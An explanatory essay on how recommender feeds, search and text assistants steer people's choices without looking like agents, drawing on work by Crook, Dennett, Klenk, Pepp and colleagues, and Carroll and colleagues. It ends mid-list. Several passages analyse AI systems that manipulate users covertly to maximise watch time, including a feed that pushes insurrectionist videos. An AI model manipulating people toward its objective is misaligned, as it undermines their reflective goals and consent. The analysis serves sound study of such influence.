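# How AI systems without agent-like cues steer human choices

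## Background: steering, agent-like cues and the intentional stance

Many of the systems that influence what people choose have no face, voice or visible intention. A recommender selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicted response, as when a short-video feed orders clips by predicted watch time. A search engine orders pages in answer to a query. A text assistant is a language model that answers questions, gives advice or suggests wording. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study how far such systems change people's choices. Some argue that people are less guarded against these systems because a ranked list does not look like an agent, meaning something that pursues goals.

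### How a video feed picks the next clip

Suppose a viewer opens a video app at 9:30 p.m., planning to watch for 15 minutes and be asleep by 10:30. Before the first clip appears, the software gathers candidate clips. A model then estimates how many seconds she would watch each one, based on her past viewing, the clip's features and what she has already seen this session. The software plays the clip with the highest estimate. When she swipes away, it logs how many seconds she watched and uses that record in later estimates.

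Engineers rely on watch time because these feeds play each clip automatically. Clicks therefore reveal little about interest, as Liu, Liu and colleagues explain in *Beyond a Scalar* (2026), whereas nearly every clip shown produces a watch time. What a watch time means depends on the clip's length, since ten seconds is almost all of a 12-second clip but an early exit from a 60-second one. A watch time longer than the clip may come from a deliberate replay or from automatic looping, and the datasets Liu and colleagues used do not show which. Long clips also allow longer watch times, so a model trained on uncorrected watch times may favour them too much. Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, add that the order of the estimates matters more than their accuracy. A clip that would hold the viewer longer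 than another needs a higher score, but the size of the difference is unimportant.

Commercial feeds usually mix watch time with other signals. In its own account of its feed, TikTok (2023) gives more weight to whether a user finishes a longer video than to whether viewer and creator are in the same country. The social network X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, which lets outsiders follow the arithmetic. For each request the software collects about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts that the user follows, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. A simple model thins the pool, and a neural network predicts the probability pₖ of each kind of reaction k. The score of a post is a weighted sum:

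S = Σ wₖ pₖ

In the 2023 code the weight w was 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, with further terms for other reactions. On these three terms, a post with predicted probabilities of 2% for a reply, 1% for a retweet and 10% for a like scores 0.33. It ranks just above a rival post with probabilities of 0.5%, 5% and 40%, which scores about 0.32. In August 2026 X published new weights, with 5.0 for a reply. If the other two weights stay the same, the first post drops to 0.16 and the rival to about 0.28, so the order reverses although users' tastes haven't changed. Li and Gao therefore separate the predictions from the weights, which are the platform's judgement.

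The basic design is at least a decade old. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described one model that gathered candidate videos and another that ranked them, and the ranking model predicted expected watch time.

### How the order can change an evening

At ten o'clock the viewer is about to stop, and the next clip starts. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, all of them Netflix employees at the time of the work, express the pull of a recommendation in one line. A title j is worth U to the viewer. When she decides, she acts as if it were worth

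V = U + b if the system recommends j, and V = U if it does not,

where b is a positive bonus. Doing something else counts as zero, and she takes the option with the highest V. Suppose that another clip is worth −0.5 to her, slightly less than going to bed. With a bonus of 1 the recommended clip reaches 0.5, and she watches it. Aridor and colleagues interpret b as the effort of searching that a recommendation saves, so the same line also describes a welcome tip. Nothing in the formula separates help from interference. For that one needs to know what the viewer wanted on reflection, which here was sleep.

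Experiments confirm that the order matters, though the size of the effect varies a good deal with what researchers compare. In the small *WatchLens* study, Kim and Lee (2026) gave 30 university students the same interface and the same 1,000 clips for four days. They changed only the list beside the playing video, which showed clips from the same category for two days and a mix of five categories for the other two. Median watch time per session was 1,079 seconds with the similar clips and 700 seconds with the mixed ones, a difference of about six minutes. The students had agreed to use the platform for at least 20 minutes a day, and neither list was ranked by predicted watch time, so the result does not carry over directly to a commercial feed.

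Tests on live platforms are far larger and find subtler changes. Gulevskaia and colleagues replaced the watch-time predictor on a major short-video platform for a random 5% of traffic and compared it with another 5% over six weeks. Users with the new predictor watched 31.16 videos per session instead of 28.52 and skipped fewer of them within three seconds, but their total viewing time did not change. At Netflix, Aridor and colleagues compared a recommender that engineers kept updating for 60 days with a frozen copy, across 8.56 million subscribers, and found 0.37% more viewing hours with the updated one. Because both tests compared a recommender with a slightly better one, they provide little evidence of what people would have chosen without a recommender. That may be the more important comparison on a service where, according to Aridor and colleagues, about 80% of viewing comes from recommendations.

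### What the systems do at the moment of choice, and what the user sees

Ordering is only one way software affects a choice. Someone who wants running shoes may start typing into a search box, which suggests "running shoes for flat feet" before she has finished. The search engine orders the shops. A shop's recommender selects twelve pairs out of several thousand, and she never sees the rest. The checkout page sets express delivery as the default. If she asks a text assistant to compare two pairs, it phrases the difference, and could describe the same shoe as "lighter" or "less durable". A video feed selects and orders clips, and also sets a default by playing the next one unless the viewer intervenes.

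An agent-like cue is a perceptible feature, such as a face, a voice, self-propelled movement or first-person speech, that leads people to treat something as an agent. Common interfaces can be roughly ranked by how much they resemble an agent to users.

| Interface | What the user perceives | Agent-like cues |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list (feed, search results, product page) | Items in an order | Almost none |
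| Autocomplete | Words that appear as the user types | Faint: an immediate response to each keystroke |
| Text assistant | Written replies in full sentences | First-person speech and turn-taking, but no voice or body |
| Voice assistant | Spoken replies | A voice, and often a name |
| Animated character or robot | A face that speaks, sometimes a body that moves | Most of the cues that people meet in one another |

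Text assistants are a borderline case. Like a ranked list, they have no face or voice, but they write in sentences and often in the first person. How agent-like they seem also depends on their design. An assistant that returns three product names and prices is close to a search page, while the same model with a human name, writing "I'd go for the second pair", is close to a voice assistant. Experiments with text assistants are therefore weaker evidence about systems without agent-like cues than experiments with rankings.

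The scale describes appearance, and a system at the bottom of it may still pursue an objective very effectively. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook gives rough ratings for a video recommender trained to maximise watch time. He rates it high on goal-directedness, fairly high on learning, and very low on embodiment. He rates its autonomy low to moderate because it acts only when a user prompts it. Computer scientists use the word "agent" without regard to appearance. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that his field has for decades viewed all its systems as agents, some of them very simple.

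### Dennett's three stances

Whether something looks like an agent is a separate question from whether it helps to treat it as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the second question by distinguishing three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. For example, in an old thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes an electrical circuit. The design stance relies on the thing's purpose. Anyone who knows that a thermostat is meant to switch the heating on below a set temperature can predict what it will do without knowing about the metals, as long as it is working properly.

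To take the intentional stance is to treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict that it will act to get what it wants. We can say, for example, that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. This correctly predicts what the thermostat will do, but we could already make the same prediction from the design stance, with fewer assumptions.

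Nobody could predict a recommender's next clip from the voltages in a data centre. An engineer who knows the predictions and the weights can use the design stance, but the viewer knows neither. Her quickest way to a good guess is to assume that the feed wants her to keep watching and thinks she likes cooking videos, so it will show her another one. The guess fails when the feed stops behaving as a rational agent with those beliefs would. A person who kept offering her cooking videos would stop once she showed she wasn't interested. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports that some users complain the feed does not take in negative feedback very well, even when they press "not interested". From the design stance, a likely reason is that the ranking relies heavily on implicit signals such as watch time, and the button is only one input among many.

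A person can use the intentional stance without believing that the thing has a mind. A chess player can say that the program wants her queen, defend the queen, and deny without contradiction that the program wants anything. Anthropomorphism is a separate concept, which means ascribing human traits or mental states to something that is not human. An owner who names her robot vacuum cleaner and apologises for stepping on it is anthropomorphising, but she is not using this to predict anything, and if asked she would probably say that the machine has no feelings. The intentional stance also does not require human traits, since people apply it every day to companies and governments.

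Psychologists often study agency attribution, which is quicker than any of these. It is a person's judgement, often automatic, that something acts in pursuit of goals. Experiments on what triggers it form a separate literature. A questionnaire that asks people whether a feed has intentions records their considered beliefs, and it may miss an automatic reaction that they would reject on reflection.

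### Words for influence

The literature uses several words for influence, and the viewer at ten o'clock, choosing between another clip and bed, can illustrate each of them.

Steering means shifting people's choices in a particular direction, whether or not the shift is wrong and whether or not anyone notices. A video feed steers a viewer if the order of its clips makes her more likely to watch another one, and a bedtime reminder steers her if it gets her to go to sleep.

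A nudge changes how options are presented so as to shift people's choices, without removing any option or changing incentives much. Autoplay is a nudge because the next clip starts by itself, but the viewer can still stop it with one tap.

Persuasion is an attempt to change a belief or a choice through a message. For example, a viewer might read on the screen that the next clip finishes the recipe she has just watched. That message is persuasion even if she goes to bed anyway, but it steers her only if it affects her choice.

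Manipulation is a disputed term for wrongful influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. A false notice that a video clip will disappear at midnight is a fairly clear example. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent or concealment, so they also disagree about whether a ranking alone can manipulate someone.

Influence is covert when the person does not notice its presence, aim or method. A viewer may think she is seeing the newest clips, unaware that the system orders them by how long it predicts she will stay. Autoplay is easy to notice, but she may not have thought about why it is there.

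### Three claims that need separate evidence

The suspicion that people are less careful with systems that do not look like agents combines three claims:

- The system changed the person's choice.
- The person did not notice.
- The absence of agent-like cues explains why the influence met so little resistance.

To show that a choice changed, researchers must compare it with what similar people choose under a different order, default or wording. The tests at Netflix and on the short-video platform make this kind of comparison, as does the student study. None of them shows whether users noticed the change. A viewer may know that the feed is built to hold her attention and still watch until midnight.

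To show that people did not notice the steering, researchers must question them or observe behaviour that would differ if they knew. The questions must be specific. Someone can know that a feed is personalised but not that it ranks by watch time, and researchers who ask only about personalisation will count her as aware.

The claim about cues is the hardest to test. It requires an experiment that applies the same influence with and without a face, a voice or first-person speech, and measures whether people resist more when the cues are present. Without that comparison, other explanations for why the viewer doesn't resist fit equally well. She may be tired, be in the habit of letting clips run, or trust the company. She also sees only one order of clips, so she would have nothing to compare it with even if a cartoon face presented them.

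## The argument that people are less careful with systems they do not see as agents

Barnaby Crook, of the University of Bayreuth, argues that recommenders put people at greater risk because they do not look like agents. His reasoning has six steps:

1. People judge automatically, from a few perceptible features, whether something is an agent.
2. Recommenders have few of these features, so people tend not to recognise them as agents.
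3. Recommenders nevertheless pursue an objective flexibly and effectively.
4. Some of them do better on that objective when users act against their own considered goals.
5. People protect their goals more carefully when they recognise an agent.
6. Users of such recommenders therefore come to more harm than they would if they recognised an agent.

Writers on AI risk often attribute the danger to agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), for example, discusses risks that agential systems create and passive ones do not. Crook adds that it is also dangerous for an agential system to look passive. Crook's argument depends mostly on the claim that recognizing a system as an agent makes people careful, which is also the claim with the least evidence.

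### Eight dimensions of agency

Crook collected properties that philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers treat as signs of agency, then merged overlapping ones to get eight dimensions. A system's scores on all eight make up its agential profile. His example is a video recommender that learns by trial and error which recommendations bring the most reward, measured by watch time. He does not try to settle whether a recommender is an agent.

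| Dimension | Meaning | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Starting actions without an outside prompt | Low to moderate | Selects videos unsupervised, but only in response to a user |
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about a particular state in varied situations | High | Training fits every recommendation to one measurable objective |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's own preferences, goals and reasons | Very low | Has no machinery for this |
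| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High | Training adjusts the whole network towards the same objective |
| Embodiment | Having a physical body in an environment | Very low | Has no body to move and does nothing to maintain its hardware |
| Flexibility | Behaving differently in different contexts | Moderate to high | Adapts to each user and a changing catalogue, but cannot develop new kinds of action |
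| Learning | Changing behaviour with experience | Fairly high | Models complex tastes from sparse data, but needs more data than an animal and cannot transfer what it learns to other tasks |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | Can plan a series of recommendations, but has no lasting memory and lies dormant between prompts |

These judgements are rough, and Crook thinks a different list of dimensions would serve his argument as well. A more serious problem is that he rates the neural network that picks the videos, while the viewer deals with the whole service. The network has no lasting memory and does nothing until she opens the app, but the service stores her viewing history, uses it the next day, and may send her notifications while the app is closed. The feed may therefore seem more persistent and active to her than he rates the network, and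 both properties help people recognise agents.

### Recognising an agent and dealing with one

What Crook calls recognition is the automatic attribution of agency. According to the psychological research he draws on, people generally see an agent only when some combination of four of the dimensions is present: embodiment, autonomy (especially self-propelled movement), goal-directedness and temporal coherence.

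Crook distinguishes recognising an agent from negotiating one, which means continuing to achieve one's own goals while dealing with it. A runner who meets a growling stray dog may slow down or turn back. The dog is hard to negotiate partly because it has a body and can act unprompted, both of which the runner can see. People are difficult opponents because they also learn quickly, adapt and pursue their goals effectively, and these properties are less visible. A recommender has no body, but Crook rates it well on flexibility, learning, structural coherence and goal-directedness, which are enough to make it difficult to negotiate.

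Goal-directedness appears on both lists, which is a problem for his argument. He writes that modern AI systems do not score highly on the dimensions that trigger recognition, yet he gives his recommender a high score on one of the four dimensions. He can reply that he claims only that the lists are partly separate, and that a single property is rarely enough for recognition. A better defence is to distinguish having a goal from displaying it. Anyone watching a dog chase a ball can see its goal in the movement. Someone watching recommended videos sees one clip after another, and would have to know which clips the system passed over to infer that it orders them to increase watch time.

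This defence, however, changes the argument to a contrast between what a system does and what its users can perceive, and users can learn to perceive more. Someone who has used a feed for three years may well have noticed that it always shows her one more item at bedtime. She might then recognise it as an agent even though it has no face. Crook infers from the profile that users fail to recognise the agent, but he has no measurements of whether they recognise it.

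### When a system is adversarial

A capable system that people overlook is dangerous only if its objective conflicts with theirs. Crook defines this conflict using higher-order goals, such as health or a career, which a person chooses on reflection, reconsiders from time to time and pursues by coordinating her actions. Without such a concept, it is hard to say that anyone acts against her own interests. Revealed preference theory, for example, infers people's preferences from their uncoerced choices, which implies that a viewer who watches until midnight got what she wanted.

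A system is adversarial towards a person, in Crook's sense, if it behaves as if maximising a measure whose value depends on her acting against her higher-order goals. Roughly, a behaviour x goes against a goal y if

P(y | x) < P(y | x′),

where x′ is a reasonable alternative. Suppose a viewer who wants to be asleep by 10:30 has a 20% chance of managing it if she starts another clip at ten, and a 90% chance if she closes the app. Starting the clip goes against her goal. Nobody has to have intended this, and the system need not represent her goals at all.

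The recommender's score "depends" on her losing sleep only in a loose sense. The score rises with every minute she watches, whether she welcomes or regrets it, and some of that watching keeps her from sleeping. Crook accepts this looser kind of dependence, since he says that a system maximising time spent meets the definition only where the extra use conflicts with the user's goals. The same recommender may therefore be harmless to her at half past nine and adversarial at ten o'clock. The definition also covers a good deal of ordinary commerce, such as a bakery selling to a customer on a diet, so it cannot show on its own that a system wrongs anyone.

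The harm attributed to a feed also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Crook compares excessive use with refraining from use. But if the viewer would otherwise have spent the hour on a rival feed, this feed did not make her lose sleep.

### A stricter account of agency

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. He uses Dennett's intentional stance to attribute goals, so a recommender counts as goal-directed. It does badly on efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation. Dung says a system lacks even minimal efficacy if it merely presents information that a human then acts on, as a ranked list does. Autoplay comes a little closer to agency because the software starts the clip and the viewer can only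 intervene.

This affects whether a recommender can count as adversarial. Dung, who is concerned with AI systems that might disempower humanity, argues that a system that waits for prompts cannot maintain an adversarial relation to humanity, because people who realise it is working against them can stop prompting it. Crook's definition doesn't require a system to act without prompts, so he can count a system that only responds as an adversary.

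The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Dung's reassurance depends on people noticing that the system acts against their interests, and Crook worries that they don't. A human in the loop offers little protection if the system works by influencing that human. Dung acknowledges that systems without autonomy or efficacy might do great harm by deceiving people. He also disregards everyday attributions of agency to AI because he thinks they are driven by superficial features such as physical appearance, which supports Crook's premise that how a system looks need not match what it can do.

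*Beyond possessive agency*, a paper on TikTok and YouTube, raises the separate objection that the power to direct users emerges from their own actions together with the algorithms. If that is right, a viewer is steered partly by her own past choices, and it is less clear what she would have to recognise to be more careful.

### Habitual overuse, condition by condition

Crook sets four conditions for saying that a system's agential profile helps to explain a harm:

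1. The person suffers harm because she acts against her higher-order goals while using the system.
2. The system is adversarial towards her.
3. Without the system's agential properties, the harm would have been absent or less severe.
4. If she had recognised the system as an agent, the harm would have been absent or less severe.

He applies them to habitual overuse of platforms with recommenders, which he calls digital addiction.

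Many users report spending more time on these platforms than they would like, and excessive use correlates with poor mental health. The reports are the better evidence of harm because they concern what people want on reflection, whereas the correlation could arise because poor mental health leads to excessive use. *Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults* describes people who come to rely on the platform to manage stress or negative emotions, and cites a review in which about a third of studies also found positive effects. This evidence supports the claim that some users are harmed, but not that use is harmful in general.

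**Conflict with the user's goals.** Companies funded by advertising need attention. Crook concedes that the measures they train their systems on are often proprietary, but infers that the systems behave as though maximising something correlated with time spent. The correlation may be loose, since the systems also use other signals, but the inference still seems reasonable for the minutes after a viewer meant to stop.

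Crook relies on two studies. Hasan and colleagues (2018) linked the use of recommenders to excessive use of video sites, and Cao and colleagues (2020) linked personalisation on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social app, to attachment and addictive behaviour. He thinks the systems' agential properties of goal-directedness, flexibility and learned strategies are the most plausible explanation for these links. The WeChat result is weak support for a claim about video feeds. According to *The Emotional Reinforcement Mechanism of and Phased Intervention Strategies for Social Media*, addiction to WeChat may involve frequent checking to keep up relationships, while on Instagram and TikTok it has more to do with visual content, likes and algorithm-driven browsing.

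Simpler design features might also cause much of the harm. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* points out that infinite scroll and autoplay remove natural stopping points, and compares feeds to slot machines because engaging content turns up unpredictably. A traditional slot machine learns nothing about the player. If a shuffled playlist with autoplay kept people up almost as late, learning and flexibility would explain little of the harm. The live tests at Netflix and on the short-video platform cannot settle this, because neither removed the recommender. A modest contribution from personalisation would be enough to meet Crook's condition, which requires only that the harm would have been less severe.

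### Would recognising an agent have helped?

Crook calls condition four the most contentious, because it is unclear what recognising a system as an agent amounts to and hard to measure it. He suggests that when people recognise an agent that might work against them, they think about how it could undermine their goals, and then avoid it, resist it or compromise, but that when they see no agent, they monitor themselves less and can form bad habits. He connects this with Bayer and colleagues' (2022) observation that habits form and endure when people monitor their own behaviour less.

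Crook's evidence comes from studies that change what a system is called. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) found that the name affects how people rate a system's properties and how much they trust it. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) found that people trusted a forecasting system more after an error if it had been called "AI" instead of "algorithmic". Crook calls this evidence merely suggestive, and it may be weaker than that. If "AI" sounds more agent-like than "algorithmic", his argument predicts more caution towards the system called "AI", but the second study found more trust. Forecasting aids also don't benefit from keeping their users up late, so trust in them may not show how careful people are with systems that do. Finally, a label changes what people consciously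 believe, whereas his argument is about an automatic judgement.

Several other explanations of overuse do not involve agents. The viewer may open the app by habit whenever she sits down. She may find it easier to let the next clip run than to decide what else to do. She may be afraid of missing out on what her friends are seeing, or she may enjoy the clips. Crook regards his mechanism as complementary to explanations from habit, psychology and design, which is reasonable, since a harm can have several causes. But condition four requires that recognition make a difference even when those other causes are present.

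Addiction is a particularly difficult case for this argument. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* defines social media addiction as an inability to voluntarily control one's use, and cites a prevalence of about 24% among users. Extra wariness may do little to help someone who cannot stop at will. It is more likely to help with ordinary overuse, where a person could stop if she thought to.

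### The worry that people see too much agency

Other philosophers worry about the opposite mistake. Placani's *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2024) discusses ELIZA, an early chat program that mostly mirrored or rearranged what users typed, in the style of a psychotherapist. People related to it as though it were a person. ELIZA is almost the reverse of a recommender, because it had a conversational interface but a very simple program.

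Placani argues that ascribing human traits to AI exaggerates what it can do and distorts four kinds of moral judgement. People may credit a system with virtues such as empathy, or with a moral status it lacks. They may hold the system responsible when the responsibility lies with its owners and developers. They may also trust it as though it had goodwill towards them.

Crook replies that the two worries are compatible. Neither "tool" nor "agent" gives people reliable intuitions about current AI, so they can overestimate its agency in one context and underestimate it in another. Placani comes close to this view when she writes that people who take a human-centred perspective can overlook the unique potential of artificial systems.

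Both mistakes can occur, but the reply leaves open what happens when someone starts to see a feed as an agent. Crook expects that person to become more cautious. Placani, however, cites experiments with autonomous vehicles and virtual agents in which people trusted systems with human characteristics more than systems without them. If the same holds for video feeds, giving one a friendly face would make overuse worse.

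These experiments do not refute Crook, because a passenger has little reason to suspect a car that is taking her where she asked to go. Human traits are also different from agency. The runner slows down for the stray dog, which is an agent but not human. The disagreement is about whether seeing an agent leads people to ask whose interests it serves. They do ask this about a growling dog, but they may not ask it about a cheerful cartoon host.

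Crook suggests that if experiments support his claim, the law could require companies to tell users that they are dealing with a partly agential system. But a user can believe such a notice and still react to the feed as she did before, much as people still see an optical illusion after someone has explained it. Going by Placani's point about responsibility, the notice might also lead users to blame the feed and forget the company that runs it.

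### An experiment to test condition four

To vary recognition alone, a researcher would give all participants the same recommender, trained on watch time, with the same catalogue and the same autoplay, and assign them at random to one of five versions:

- the ordinary feed
- the feed with a moving pattern that does not look like an agent
- the feed with a shape that moves by itself and visibly pursues something, but has no human traits
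- the feed with a friendly human character
- the feed with a written notice that the system selects clips to keep people watching

The moving pattern is needed because any interruption gives people a chance to stop. The non-human shape and the friendly character would help separate the effect of agency from that of warmth, and the notice would test Crook's policy proposal. Because the recommender responds to what people watch, the groups would soon see different clips. The researcher could limit this by freezing the model and, in a companion study, showing every group the same sequence.

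Participants would state their goals in advance, including when they want to stop watching each evening. The researcher would mainly measure how many minutes they watch after that time, along with their sleep. Minutes watched before the stopping time would provide a comparison, because a cue that makes people protect their goals should mostly reduce later viewing, whereas one that merely annoys them should reduce both. The researcher would also record enjoyment, and would need to measure recognition with both a questionnaire and a task that captures quick reactions.

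The study would have to run for several weeks, because the proposed harm is a habit, and it should include both new and long-standing users. If condition four holds, the agent-like shape should raise recognition and reduce late viewing more than the moving pattern does. If recognition rose but people stayed up just as late, the condition would fail for this kind of overuse, even if the recommender had caused all the extra viewing.

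## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

A recommender can be adversarial in Crook's sense although nobody intended it. Manipulation is a more serious charge, and most philosophers who write about it think that a manipulator must intend something. It is then hard to say whether a video feed manipulates a viewer when it keeps her up until midnight. Three claims all look plausible:

- Manipulation requires an intention.
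- Recommenders have no intentions.
- Some recommenders manipulate people.

Three claims about recommenders cannot all be true: that manipulation requires an intention, that recommenders have no intentions, and that recommenders manipulate people. Some philosophers reject the first claim. Others reject the third and blame the people who build and run recommenders. A third option is to define intention by behaviour, in which case a recommender might have one.

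### Hidden influence

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) draws on their work to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she does not. Manipulation is influence she doesn't know about.

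This explains well what is wrong with manipulation. People cannot consent to an influence they haven't noticed, and they may fail to resist it. For example, a viewer who wrongly believes that her feed shows the newest clips first cannot object to the real order.

However, some manipulation is open. Suppose a man sulks until his partner cancels an evening out. She sees the sulking, knows what it is for and gives in. He has not persuaded her, since she resents it. Carroll and colleagues cite one definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option. The sulking hardly fits that definition, since she could have gone out anyway.

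The definition also requires intention. Anyone who accepts it and thinks recommenders have no intentions must conclude that only people manipulate, using recommenders as tools.

### Indifference to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, gives up the claim that manipulation requires an intention. He starts from an ideal of persuasion, in which we influence people by showing them reasons to do, believe or feel something. In his view, influence is manipulative if it serves a particular goal and the means are chosen because they work rather than to reveal reasons.

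Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters rational arguments, but only because she believes arguments are the best way to win the election. Klenk thinks she still manipulates them, because she cares only about whether her tactics work.

A goal in this sense doesn't require a mind. A web page that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, even if no designer set out to trap anyone. YouTube's "watch next" recommender likewise has the function of keeping people watching, and it can recommend an extremist video regardless of whether the video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

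Klenk suggests applying the view by comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. But this comparison would count the politician as not manipulative, because she would give the same arguments either way. It would be better to ask what she would do if different methods worked. If voters stopped responding to arguments and she switched to scare stories, the switch would show that she is indifferent to revealing reasons. A feed trained only on watch time is indifferent in the same way, since it shows informative clips only as long as they keep people watching.

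The main objection to Klenk's view is that it counts too much as manipulation. A parent who sings a child to sleep has a goal, and chooses singing because it works rather than to show the child reasons for sleeping. Klenk himself worries about classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative. This result is less troubling for him because he does not think manipulation is always seriously wrong. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he accepts that flirting or paternalistic advice may involve a minor injustice and still be permissible overall. But if manipulation can be this trivial, saying that a video feed manipulates is a weaker criticism.

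In the same chapter, Klenk argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, regardless of who or what caused the behaviour. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. If Iago turned out to be a robot, Othello could make the same complaint about how he came to his belief. On this view, the behaviour of a feed's users could count as manipulated even if the feed has no intentions. But to decide whether it does, we would first need to know what the users are owed.

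### Influence explained by its function

Pepp, Sterken and colleagues also drop the requirement of intention in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024), a short version of their paper *Manipulative Machines*. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who wants to show people videos and advertisements that interest them. The software measures interest by watch time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos that urge insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't stop watching. The engineer did not foresee this, yet the feed seems to have manipulated at least the viewers who were repelled.

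The definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making is too broad. Suppose Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger at dinner who looks very much like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger did not manipulate him.

Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition. A feature or behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to bypass people's reasoning partly explains why it is there. The stranger would look the same whatever effect this had on Daniel. But the feed shows propaganda partly because it gets people to watch more than they would rationally choose to. Training creates this connection by reinforcing whatever raised watch time before.

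It can be hard to tell whether a real feed meets this condition, because watch time does not separate the minutes people were glad to spend from the ones they regretted. If most of the minutes came from people who were glad to watch, the tendency to bypass reasoning might explain little of what the feed shows.

The condition also gives odd results outside technology. Babies' cries presumably evolved partly because they make adults act before thinking, but few people would say that a newborn manipulates its parents. One could accept that it does, in a harmless sense, but the account would then face the same problem as Klenk's.

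### Only people manipulate

One can also hold that manipulation requires intention and so deny that recommenders manipulate anyone. On this view, people who complain that an algorithm manipulates them are speaking loosely about the engineers and companies behind it.

This has the advantage of identifying someone who can answer for the influence. Sometimes there is also evidence of intent. Klenk cites Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said that the people building the site knew it would exploit a vulnerability in human psychology.

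Pepp and colleagues object that the engineer in their example was not trying to manipulate anyone. That engineer wanted to find videos people would like and used watch time only as a measure, so the objection is weaker for an engineer who wanted watch time itself. According to Pepp and colleagues, most philosophers working on the topic think that manipulators intend to get their target to do something and show too little concern for the target as an agent. Someone who sets out to make people watch for longer, and doesn't care how, may meet both conditions without having thought of propaganda. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly requires only that manipulators intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it.

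A company can also become reckless after launching a feed in good faith. If it learns from its own surveys that many users regularly stay up later than they meant to, and changes nothing, it can no longer say that it didn't know.

We may be able to decide who is responsible without deciding who manipulates. Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm the manipulator, but they think the company has a duty to take precautions before releasing it, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for controlling it.

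### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues discuss four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not propose a single definition.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn to act on it. Manipulative behavior is also possible without an incentive, because an untrained network with random settings could produce it by an extraordinary coincidence.

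Intent is meant to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition does not address whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for safety.

There is no agreed way to test for intent, but one of the definitions they discuss, by their co-author Henry Ashton, draws on criminal law. A system intends a result if:

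- it could have acted differently
- it can observe whether the result occurs
- it foresees that its action will cause the result
- the result benefits it

A recommender that plays a clip for a viewer at ten o'clock could have played a different one. It predicts how long she will watch, records how long she does, and counts more watching as success, so it seems to intend that she keep watching. But it doesn't record when she falls asleep, so it does not intend that she lose sleep.

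Like Dennett's intentional stance, this approach depends on whether it makes sense to interpret a system's behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Carroll and colleagues also require the behaviour to look like the result of planning. They suggest that it could help to test, as Zachary Kenton and colleagues do, whether a system would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat would fail this test, although the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well enough. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder.

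If cooking videos stopped holding people's attention, a recommender that engineers retrain every day would soon show fewer of them. A copy that was no longer retrained might adapt much less, which suggests that any intent belongs to the recommender together with its training.

If intention means this, some recommenders have intentions, and the puzzle disappears. But philosophers who say that manipulation requires an intention may mean something more demanding, such as a plan that someone has adopted and could reconsider. A recommender with intent only in the behavioural sense would not meet that requirement.

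Covertness comes in degrees. A person may not know how a system makes decisions, how engineers trained it, or even that it is operating. Carroll and colleagues think it is unclear which of these matters, and doubt that one answer fits every context. They also suggest that familiarity may lead people to overlook recommenders. Crook has a similar worry, but familiarity is a different explanation from a lack of agent-like cues.

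Harm is difficult to include in a definition of manipulation because people disagree about what is harmful. Changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations because many people keep the default. Carroll and colleagues say this might be beneficial manipulation, but it could also be called harmful because it bypasses deliberation.

A definition of manipulation that ignored both harm and covertness would include a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it must act on that incentive to be useful.

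### Four hard cases

The accounts disagree about some fairly ordinary cases. Suppose that:

- a subscription takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel
- an engineer trains a feed on watch time, wanting only watch time
- a shop preselects express delivery and tells customers that it earns more this way
- a shop's text assistant announces that it promotes the shop's own brand, then gives accurate arguments for it

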